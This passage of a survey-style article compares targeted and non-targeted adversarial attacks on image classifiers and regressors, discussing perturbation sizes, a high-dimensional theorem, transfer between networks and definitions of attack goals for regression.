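|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
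| L0 | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| L0 | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 | 108 |

(For ImageNet, the column headings in the paper are "untargeted" and "least likely", while its text describes the best and worst of 100 random targets.)

The answer depends heavily on the norm. On ImageNet, the hardest class needs 2.5 times the L∞ perturbation of the easiest but over 100 times as many changed pixels. Part of the reason is that, after rounding, a pixel value cannot change by less than 1/255, or about 0.0039. The easiest class needed an average of 0.004, so nearly every image needed only this minimum, and the true L∞ ratio may be larger than the measured one.

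The CIFAR-10 ratios are somewhat too high. The network already misclassified about 20% of the images, and Carlini and Wagner point out that the easiest target for those images requires no change. If a fifth of the distances averaged to get 0.17 are zero, the rest average about 0.21, and the L2 ratio for a random target falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The ImageNet figures avoid this problem because they cover only images that the network classified correctly.

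How well an attack searches can matter more than whether it must reach a chosen class. DeepFool, which accepts any wrong class, needed an average L2 perturbation of 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 1.76 and 0.33 to force a random class, and 0.51 to force the hardest class on CIFAR-10. A weak search can also make a chosen class look unreachable. Even with no limit on step size, the fast gradient sign method reached a random target on only 42% of MNIST images and never reached the hardest one.

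### The same pictures at four resolutions

ImageNet pictures are larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, but they also have different subjects, a different network and 100 times as many classes. Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing their results across models for this kind of reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues isolated the effect of size better by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. They used three data sets:

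- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the classifier has to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

Each data set came in versions of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The researchers trained four architectures at each resolution: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each architecture had a standard version and three defended ones, which used adversarial training, JPEG compression or a denoiser. There were 192 models in all. The attack was PGD under L2. It took small steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded, so it approximates the minimum-norm form.

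Perturbation size here is the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 size divided by the number of input values. The main figure reported is the error within which 90% of attacks succeed. On VegSeed at 400 pixels, this was 0.0000432 for non-targeted attacks and 0.0000971 for targeted attacks averaged over all target classes. Their square roots give typical changes of about 1.7/255 and 2.5/255 per colour value.

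The next table shows the ratio of targeted to non-targeted error for the most robust model at each resolution. The number in brackets is the square root of this ratio, which is the ratio of L2 distances.

| Data set | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
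| Food-30 | average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

Forcing a chosen class took between 1.5 and 2 times the distance of a non-targeted attack on average, and at most about 2.5 times for the hardest class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked every pair of source and target classes and found that the attack was feasible in practice for all of them. The ratio falls as resolution rises on VegSeed and Food-30, although only the Food-30 average falls at every step. On ResynthDB it falls and then rises to slightly above its starting value. The researchers attribute this to numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations there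 are extremely small.

Another possible cause is that the most robust model sometimes changed with resolution. For ResynthDB, it was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels and an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256. At 400 it was the CLIP model with JPEG compression, which shrinks every picture to 224 pixels before classifying it. So the jump at 400 coincides with a new architecture, a new defence and a network that does not process all 400 pixels. VegSeed also changed model once, after 64 pixels. Only Food-30 used the same kind of model throughout, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which makes it the fairest test of resolution. Its average distance ratio fell modestly, from 1.89 to 1.62.

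The attacks also became easier by the researchers' measure. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels on each side, the squared error needed for a non-targeted attack fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 22 on ResynthDB, so each pixel needed a smaller change. But the larger images have 39 times as many values to change. Multiplying the error by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total L2 distance, which rose on all three data sets, for example from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed.

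### A theorem about high dimensions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a theorem in which the extra distance for a chosen class becomes negligible, relative to the non-targeted distance, as the number of input values n grows. It extends an earlier result on non-targeted attacks and relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that fills at least half the volume is close to almost every point. Take the cube of all possible images, with each value between 0 and 1. The share of its volume farther than r from such a set is at most:

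$$e^{-\pi r^2}$$

This is enough for a non-targeted attack, because if the classifier assigns less than half the cube to the true class, the other classes together fill more than half, so most points are close to an error. A target class may fill far less than half the cube, so the proof for a targeted attack needs two steps.

First, suppose every class fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, and enlarge the target's region by slightly more than:

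$$r_0=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

The enlarged region must fill at least half the cube. Otherwise the points outside it would fill more than half, and the original target region would lie farther than r₀ from all of them. By the inequality above, the target region would then fill less than V₀, which contradicts the assumption.

Second, enlarging the region again by a distance r leaves at most e^(−πr²) of the cube outside it. If the images of the source class are at most U times as dense as a uniform distribution anywhere in the cube, at most a fraction Ue^(−πr²) of them lie outside the enlarged region. A targeted attack therefore needs a distance of r + r₀ for the same guarantee that a non-targeted attack gets with r.

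Write γ for the squared error per value, so that r² = nγ. The targeted error that suffices is then:

$$\gamma_t=\gamma\left(1+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n\gamma}}\right)^{2}$$

The paper states this with c = 2, although its proof needs only c = 1. With either value, the fraction under the root shrinks as n grows, and the ratio of γ_t to γ approaches 1.

As an example, take 15 classes of equal volume and γ = 0.0001, which is a typical change of about 2.5/255 per value:

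| Colour picture | Number of values | Squared-error ratio, c = 2 | Squared-error ratio, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

As distances, the paper's version of the bound falls from 2.7 times the non-targeted distance to 1.3 times.

### Why the theorem does not explain the measurements

The measured ratios on VegSeed, which has 15 classes, also fall between 64 and 400 pixels. But the theorem needs U to stay bounded as the pictures grow, and the researchers' own data contradict this. They drew the tightest box they could around the images of each class, after rotating the axes to follow the main directions in which those images vary. A class confined to a small box must be dense inside it. They summarised the volume of each box by a number λ:

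$$\text{volume}=e^{-\lambda n}$$

If λ stays above zero, the volume shrinks exponentially with n. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. At 96 pixels n is 27,648, so the density somewhere in the box is at least e to the power of about 80,000. With γ = 0.0001, the theorem multiplies this by only e^(−8.7). Its lower bound on the success probability is then a hugely negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

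The volumes are rough estimates. To compute them, the researchers needed more images per class than values per image, so they turned VegSeed's 300 photographs per class into 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. Even allowing for the roughness of the estimates, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the guarantee to be meaningful. When classes are tightly confined, the theorem gives no reason to expect attacks to succeed, but the classifier isn't necessarily robust, because the classes may still lie close together.

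Another difference is that the theorem fixes γ, while the experiments fixed the success rate at 90%. For 15 equal classes, the extra distance r₀ is 0.93 in every dimension. It becomes relatively small only because, with γ fixed, the non-targeted distance √(nγ) grows from 1.1 at 64 pixels to 6.9 at 400. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, so that U = 1, a 90% success rate would be guaranteed at any resolution by a distance of 0.86 for non-targeted attacks and 1.78 for targeted ones. The ratio of these distances would not depend on image size. Real images are also much farther than 1.78 from the target classes, with a measured targeted distance of 5.6 on VegSeed at 64 pixels.

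The theorem is also limited in what it implies about the ratio, because r and r + r₀ are only upper limits on the distances an attacker needs, and the attacker may need much less. These limits can get closer in ratio even if the true distances do not. At 400 pixels, the measured VegSeed ratios of 2.25 on average and 3.15 for the hardest class are both above the 1.6 in the example.

The assumption that every class fills a fixed share of the cube is harder to judge. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair amount of room. But accuracy is measured on photographs, which by their own estimates occupy almost none of the cube, and a classifier could assign most of the rest, which is noise, to a few classes. The argument still works for fairly small regions, because V₀ enters only through a logarithm. If a class fills one millionth of the cube,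 r₀ rises only from 0.93 to 2.1.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, had already objected that image data do not meet such density assumptions, and they look for the cause in the networks instead. A neuron with n inputs usually starts with random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps its output at a steady scale. An L∞ attack can shift that output in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about √n. They prove that the gradients of most common architectures grow in this way before training, whatever the data, and their experiments show that the effect persists afterwards unless training strongly penalises large gradients.

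This can explain why attacks need less change per pixel in larger pictures, but it does not by itself explain why the ratio between targeted and non-targeted attacks falls. In the linear formula, the distance to each rival class is a margin divided by the dual norm of a weight difference. If all these norms grow by the same factor, every distance shrinks by that factor and the ratios don't change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the architecture is responsible.

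### More classes bring an error closer

With two classes the ratio is exactly 1. Extra classes give a non-targeted attacker more chances to find a nearby one but do not help an attacker who needs a particular one. Suppose the distances to the rivals are independent and spread evenly between 1 and 3. A random target is then at distance 2 on average. The nearest rival is at 1.2 on average when there are 9 rivals and at 1.002 when there are 999, so the ratio rises from about 1.7 to 2.0.

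Several experiments confirm that errors become easier to cause as the number of classes grows. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained networks on growing subsets of the classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), and robustness tended to fall as classes were added. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) kept the total at 10,000 training images, to rule out the effect of additional data, and still found a decline under the fast gradient sign method.

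*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) merged some of the CIFAR-10 classes into a single "other" class and repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings. Going from ten output classes to six helped little, but going to four or two made the model much more robust. None of these studies measured the ratio between targeted and non-targeted distances. They also trained a new network for each number of classes, which can move the boundaries between the classes that remain.

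Carlini and Wagner's L2 ratios also rise with the number of classes, from 1.9 on CIFAR-10 (or about 1.6 after the correction) to 3.0 on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's higher resolution might be expected to lower them. However, the number of classes does not predict how the ratios rank across Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' data sets. At 400 pixels, the average ratio was highest on ResynthDB, which has the fewest classes.

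### Some pairs are much closer than others

The extra distance also depends on where the attack starts and which class it must reach. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot and colleagues attacked 10,000 MNIST digits, targeting each of the nine other classes in turn. Their attack picks pixels that raise the target's score while lowering the other classes' scores, and turns those pixels fully on. It reached the target in 97.05% of cases, changing 4.03% of the pixels on average when it succeeded. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy starting points, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were very hard.

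These results probably depend heavily on the attack, which can add ink but not erase it. Added strokes can make a 1 resemble many other digits, but turning an 8 into a 1 would mean removing most of it. Carlini and Wagner's attacks can both add and erase ink. In their sample images, the most visible change came from turning a 7 into a 6, even though 7 had been an easy starting point for Papernot and colleagues.

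Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during each attack. For difficult class pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped predicting the original class. After that, reaching the target class took about the same number of further changes for every pair.

On natural images, forcing a chosen class tends to be easier when that class is similar to the true one. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) tested 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 for every source and target class, with a budget of 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, the attacks moved images fairly easily among the six animal classes, but less easily between animals and vehicles. The pattern was weaker on an ordinary network. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found groups of classes within which images easily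 move from one class to another. The relative robustness of classes was fairly consistent across attacks and defences, which suggests that it depends largely on the data set.

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) chose target classes by comparing the meanings of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. They measured similarity with three pretrained models and WordNet, a database of word relations. They then aimed five attacks on three networks at the most similar and the least similar class.

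| Target | Reached the target | Changed the prediction at all |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar name | 46–56% | about 80% or more |
| Least similar name | 39–44% | 77–80% |

The ranges cover the four ways of measuring similarity, and each figure is an average over all attacks and networks, including weak one-step attacks. Attacks were less likely to reach a distant target, but they disturbed the prediction about as often, because many that missed the target still caused an error. Some classes are also hard to reach from almost any original class. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), attacks built using a different model reached "bicycle" on 95.3% of images and "road" on 14.6%.

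The repair method in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* moves a flagged input to the nearest other class. Recovering the right answer this way is harder after a targeted attack, because the input has usually moved farther from where it started. If the attacker chose a class that the model had ranked low, the region of a third class may lie between the altered input and its original class, in which case the repair produces another wrong answer.

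## Why do forced outputs carry over poorly to other models?

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can compute a perturbation on a different model, the source, and try it on the hidden model, the receiver. If the perturbation also works on the receiver, the attack transfers.

A perturbation made for one model can transfer to another in two senses, either by causing some error or by producing the class the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a pig until ResNet50 outputs "airliner", but a second network outputs "wombat" for the same picture. Then the error has transferred but not the chosen class. Forcing a chosen class on a model the attacker can see is mostly a matter of making the perturbation somewhat larger, but that may not help at all in getting the class to transfer to another model.

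### The first measurements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how well targeted and non-targeted attacks transfer between five ImageNet networks. They took 100 images that all five classified correctly and, for each one, picked a target class far in meaning from the true class. They attacked each network and tested the resulting images on the other four. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, whereas an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows at most 16.

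| Source | Receivers made an error | Receivers gave the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81–89% | 1–2% |
| ResNet-101 | 79–88% | 1–3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77–82% | 1–4% |
| VGG-16 | 78–95% | 1–2% |
| GoogLeNet | 61–81% | 0–1% |

Over the 20 pairs of networks, the averages are 80% for non-targeted attacks (middle column) and 1.6% for targeted ones (last column). The targeted attacks had reached their target for every image on the source network, and larger perturbations did not improve their transfer.

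Part of this gap arises because any of 999 classes counts as an error, but only one counts as the target. A receiver that picked a wrong class at random every time would pick the target in about 2 of the 2,000 trials. The real receivers picked it in 31, so the perturbations carried some information about the target from one network to another, but very little.

Targeted attacks carried over much more often when they were computed on several networks at once. When Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on four of the five networks, the fifth gave the chosen class on 11% to 46% of images, depending on which network they had left out. Non-targeted attacks computed the same way made the fifth network err on at least 94% of images, with a smaller perturbation.

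Kurakin and colleagues organised a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference with separate tracks for non-targeted and targeted attacks. Teams submitted 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defended classifiers. Each attack had to alter 5,000 unseen images, with an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16/255. The same team won both attack tracks, scoring 78.2% for causing errors and 40.2% for producing the chosen class. The best of the organisers' own simple attacks scored 34.6% and 20.0%, respectively.

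The 40.2% probably overstates how well targeted attacks transferred. The winning team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed them at widely used public networks. Many of its successes may therefore have been against defences built on those same networks. Its non-targeted entry, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) also describes, attacked eight networks at once, while its targeted entry attacked two at the smallest budget and five at the others.

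### Boundaries that agree only near the true class

One explanation is that networks agree on the boundary of the true class but not on which classes lie beyond it. In an extreme version of the three-class example, a second classifier is identical to the first except that the labels B and C are swapped. Its region for A is the same, so every perturbation that causes an error in one classifier also causes an error in the other. But a perturbation that forces C in the first always gives B in the second, and one that forces B always gives C.

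Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in their networks. They examined a two-dimensional slice of the input space around a picture of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random perpendicular direction. The five networks had nearly the same boundary around the true class. Farther out they assigned different classes, and even the three ResNets differed. Each network assigned between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 classes across the slice, so a search within the slice could not have reached most targets on any network.

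A second slice, taken along a targeted perturbation computed on every network except ResNet-101, helps explain why attacking several networks works. The regions where the four attacked networks predicted the target class largely overlapped, and ResNet-101 had a smaller region with almost the same centre. So there are inputs that several networks assign to the target class, but a search on one network is unlikely to end at one of them.

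This evidence is only suggestive, because both slices pass through one picture and show two of its roughly 150,000 dimensions. Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other. So the networks share a boundary in some directions but do not generally respond alike to small changes.

### Gradients that shrink near the target

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) attribute much of the poor transfer to the attacks themselves. Most targeted attacks lowered cross-entropy on the target class t and stopped after 20 steps or fewer. Yu and colleagues showed that the gradient of that loss shrinks once the source is confident in the target. The attack has succeeded on the source by then, but it may need to go further before a receiver also outputs the target. Zhao and colleagues therefore minimised −z_t, where z_t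 is the target's logit. The derivative of this logit loss with respect to z_t stays at −1 however confident the source becomes.

They tested both losses on 1,000 ImageNet-like images with an L∞ budget of 16/255, using four networks, each as both source and receiver. The table gives the percentage of images on which the receiver output the chosen class. The first three rows use ResNet-50 as the source, and the last row averages all 12 source-receiver pairs.

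| Receiver | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| All 12 pairs | 6.1 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 22.7 |

The two losses give similar results at first, and the gap widens with more steps, which fits the idea of a shrinking gradient. Non-targeted attacks converge much faster, so a limit of 20 steps had mainly weakened the targeted ones. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reran the logit attack with the original code and got similar figures for ResNet-50: 71.8%, 62.4% and 10.9% after 300 steps.

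The improvement was uneven, and the logit attack's success rate never exceeded 13.2% with VGG-16 or Inception v3 as the source. Using several sources raised success much further. With four ResNets as sources and ten target classes, the logit attack forced the chosen class on 99.4% of images on DenseNet-121 and 97.7% on VGG-16. With half the budget, the rates were 92.6% and 87.0%. Chosen classes can therefore transfer well, at least when the receiver is a convolutional network of the same period.

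The logit loss helped most with unlikely targets. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class ranked second on the original image, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, the figures were 25.1% and 52.8%, respectively. Testing only easy targets would therefore have hidden the logit loss's advantage on hard ones.

A shrinking gradient cannot fully explain the difference between the losses, because the attacks in this comparison rescaled the gradient to a fixed size at every step and then used only its signs. A gradient a hundred times smaller therefore leads to the same step, unless rounding errors dominate. The losses' gradients also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to its rivals', while the logit loss raises the target's logit regardless of the others. Zhao and colleagues found that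 the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, which also compares the target with a rival, did consistently worse than the logit loss, so the gradient's direction may matter as much as its size.

### Fitting the source too closely

An attack can also rely on peculiarities of the source model, much as a model can fit the noise in its training data. The clearest evidence comes from non-targeted attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks under common settings, most of them with ResNet-50 as the source and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives error rates for three of the simplest attacks. The last column is an average over seven other undefended networks.

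| Attack | Errors on the source | Errors on the receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| The same method, ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the attack's success on the source model but reduced it on the receiving models. Momentum, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to each new one, more than made up for that drop. The winners of the 2017 contest had introduced momentum to improve transfer, arguing that it steadies the search and keeps it out of poor local optima that work only on the source model.

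For targeted attacks, the best evidence comes from random changes to the image. Zhao and colleagues randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation had to work on many versions of it. This on its own made the chosen classes transfer substantially to other models, while neither momentum nor gradient smoothing made much difference by itself. The random changes may also explain why running the attacks for 300 steps helped them transfer instead of tying them more closely to the source model.

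Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, suggest that the overfitting happens in regions unlike natural images, where gradients lead the search and training has given networks little reason to agree. To suppress the unnatural part of the perturbation, they shrank the image by a tenth and enlarged it again before each gradient computation. Across 12 receivers, this raised the average error rate under PGD from 15.2% to 20.2%. The result supports overfitting in general more than their explanation of where it happens, because resizing removes fragile fine detail whatever made it fragile. With ResNet-50 as the source, their full method raised PGD's success rate at forcing a chosen class only from 0.01% to 0.24%.

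Overfitting to the source model and a poor loss are compatible explanations, since either can end the search at an input that only the source model assigns to the target class. The other model may still misclassify that input if the two models share a boundary around the true class.

### The gap in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran several of the attacks in their benchmark in both targeted and non-targeted form, including five that transform the image or the network before computing gradients. They used ResNet-50 as the source model and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The averages below cover transfer to seven undefended models: VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception v3, and the transformer-based networks ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin.

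| Attack | Change before each gradient | Any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | learned combination of image transformations | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | shuffled and rotated blocks of the image | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | local warping | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| OPS | random transformations and random perturbations | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| STM | mixing with restyled copies of the image | 79.3% | 15.1% |

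Four of the attacks lose between 56 and 73 percentage points when they must produce a chosen class, even though the targeted versions took 300 steps and the non-targeted ones ten. L2T loses only eight, and its average on these receiving models is higher than that of any purpose-built targeted attack in the benchmark, the best of which reaches 61.9%. So the size of the gap in 2026 depends mainly on the attack.

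Success also depends on the model receiving the adversarial images. L2T forced the chosen class on 93.6% of images on Visformer but 41.5% on ViT. On an adversarially trained network, it forced the chosen class on only 0.2% of images, although the network misclassified 48.6% under the non-targeted version. Most of those errors probably had little to do with transfer, because the network misclassified about 39% of images under even the weakest attacks in the benchmark. The error rate includes mistakes the network would make without any attack, but it would almost never output a randomly assigned target by chance.

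Results also vary between studies. The logit attack forced the chosen class on VGG-16 for 22.8% of images in this benchmark, compared with 62.7% in the original experiments. Even against the source model, it succeeded on only 57.2% of images in the benchmark, so the search itself was weaker. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer published weights for ResNets are more robust than older ones, which makes comparisons between studies less reliable.

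Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used 500 images that every network in the comparison classified correctly, which rules out errors made without an attack. Their source was an ordinary ResNet-50 and their receivers were ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, all undefended. Of the seven attacks they tried, OPS transferred best in every setting:

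| L∞ budget | Any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 71.9% | 11.7% |
| 4/255 | 14.3% | 0.3% |

All these attacks ran for ten steps, which is probably too few to test the targeted goal fairly. OPS reached the target on the source model for at least 95% of images, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that transfer can keep improving long after an attack succeeds on the source model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that non-targeted scores at 16/255 may exaggerate transfer, because a strong perturbation can damage an image enough to confuse any network. Such damage would widen the gap between non-targeted and targeted scores, since it can cause errors but is very unlikely to produce one particular class. But the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the errors, because plain PGD with the same budget and source caused errors on only 6.2% of images. When the researchers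 computed the PGD perturbations on an adversarially trained Swin-B instead, the average error rate on four ordinary networks was 78.5%, higher than OPS achieved from the ordinary ResNet-50.

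## What counts as success when the output is a number?

A classifier's output is either right or wrong, but a regressor's output is rarely exactly right. It might predict that a house will sell for 412,300 euros when the house sells for 415,000, even if nobody has tampered with the input. An error alone therefore doesn't make an attack successful, and the attacker has to decide how large the error should be, or in which direction.

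A classifier has decision boundaries, so there is a smallest perturbation that changes its output. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, point out that regression has no natural margin of this kind. Choosing a target is also a problem, because a regressor can output infinitely many values. Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, give this as the reason most attacks on regressors had been non-targeted. By 2024, researchers had written several formal definitions of an adversarial attack on regression that disagreed with one another, yet *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) stated that none existed.

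Regressors are easier to attack in one respect. Their output usually changes with every small step, so the attacker can optimise the error itself instead of a surrogate loss. If the regressor has a single output, the choice of error measure hardly matters. Squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss (squared for small errors, linear for large ones) all grow as the output moves away from the true value, so the same perturbation maximises all three. Their gradients also have the same signs, so PGD under L∞ takes the same steps.

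### Five goals

Let f(x) be the regressor's output on x, and let y be the true value. The literature contains five goals:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{largest error:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ |f(x+\delta)-y|\\
\text{error beyond a tolerance:}\quad & |f(x+\delta)-y|\ \ge\ \theta\\
\text{push in one direction:}\quad & \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ s\,f(x+\delta),\qquad s=+1\ \text{or}\ -1\\
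\text{output in a chosen range:}\quad & a\ \le\ f(x+\delta)\ \le\ b\\
\text{output near a chosen value:}\quad & \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ |f(x+\delta)-t|
\end{aligned}$$

A non-targeted attack on a regressor usually aims to make the error as large as possible. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018), for example, assumes an attacker who maximises the squared error with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The result is the size of an error, so this goal gives no attack success rate. It also means that every input has an adversarial example. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* defines one as the point within the budget where the output deviates most, and such a point exists however small the deviation is.

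An attack on a regressor can be counted as successful if it changes the output by at least a tolerance θ. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) used this criterion in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, where they attacked models that steer a car from camera images. They added artificial fog to the images instead of a norm-bounded perturbation, and required the steering angle to change by at least θ. Their loss is θ minus the deviation, which keeps falling as the deviation grows past θ, so the search continues toward the largest deviation even after the attack has succeeded.

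Many attackers care about the direction of the error. An electricity company that underestimates demand may have to cut customers off, while one that overestimates it pays for power it does not need. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, therefore minimise γf(x + δ), where γ = 1 pushes the demand forecast down and γ = −1 pushes it up. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), on financial forecasts, also assumes a realistic attacker would choose the direction of the error.

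*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes another way to make a directional attack. It turns a single output v into the pair (v, −v) and treats the two numbers as the logits of two classes, so that attacks written for classifiers can run on a regressor. Lowering the first logit relative to the second lowers v.

In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate quantities such as drowsiness from brain signals. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the output by at least t, and looked for the smallest perturbation that did so. Koren and colleagues object that this criterion guarantees a minimum change but does not limit how extreme the output becomes.

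An extreme output may reveal the attack. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, therefore let the attacker set lower and upper bounds on the forecast and seek the largest error within them. With PGD, they maximise the error minus a penalty, weighted by 1,000, for forecasts outside the bounds.

The last goal is an output as close as possible to a chosen value t. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) treats this goal and the largest-error goal as one problem. The attacker switches between them by changing a sign and the reference value, much as an attacker on a classifier changes a sign and a label. A numerical search will rarely hit a real number exactly, so a success rate needs a tolerance here too. Koren and colleagues accept outputs within κ of the target, and chose κ with the help of an informal user survey.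 For a single output, this is the same as targeting the range from t − κ to t + κ.

Papers use overlapping names for these attacks. Meng and colleagues call their goal a "target attack", and Heinrich and colleagues count a push in one direction as semi-targeted. Here, a directional attack only has to push the output up or down, a semi-targeted attack must bring it inside a chosen range, and a targeted attack must bring it to a chosen value.

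### Every value between two ends

For a regressor with a single output, two values can determine which of the infinitely many targets an attacker can reach. Let ℓ be the lowest output that any allowed perturbation produces, and u the highest. If the output changes continuously with the input and the allowed inputs form a connected set, the attacker can produce every value between ℓ and u.

A norm budget combined with lower and upper bounds on each input value defines a convex set, so the straight line from the input that gives ℓ to the input that gives u stays inside it. The output changes continuously along this line, so it takes every value between ℓ and u. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use this property for neural networks, after showing that the common types of layer are continuous.

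The reachable set is therefore the interval from ℓ to u, and its two ends settle all five goals:

| Goal | What the attacker can achieve within the budget |
|---|---|
| Largest error | the larger of u − y and y − ℓ |
| Error of at least θ | possible if u ≥ y + θ or ℓ ≤ y − θ |
| Push up, or push down | u, or ℓ |
| Output between a and b | possible if a ≤ u and b ≥ ℓ |
| Output t | possible if ℓ ≤ t ≤ u; otherwise the nearer end is the best result |

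An attacker who has found the two end inputs can use bisection to reach any target t between their outputs. At each step, the attacker halves the path between the inputs and keeps the half on which the output crosses t. The final perturbation is within the budget, though usually not the smallest that would work.

Causing any error in a classifier is exactly as hard as reaching the easiest target. For a regressor the relation is reversed, because the largest-error attack ends at ℓ or u, the hardest targets. By the continuity argument, if a perturbation of some size reaches u, perturbations no larger can reach every value between f(x) and u, so the easiest targets are those closest to the original prediction. Classes have no such order, and an attacker who can turn "hog" into "airliner" may not be able to produce any other class.

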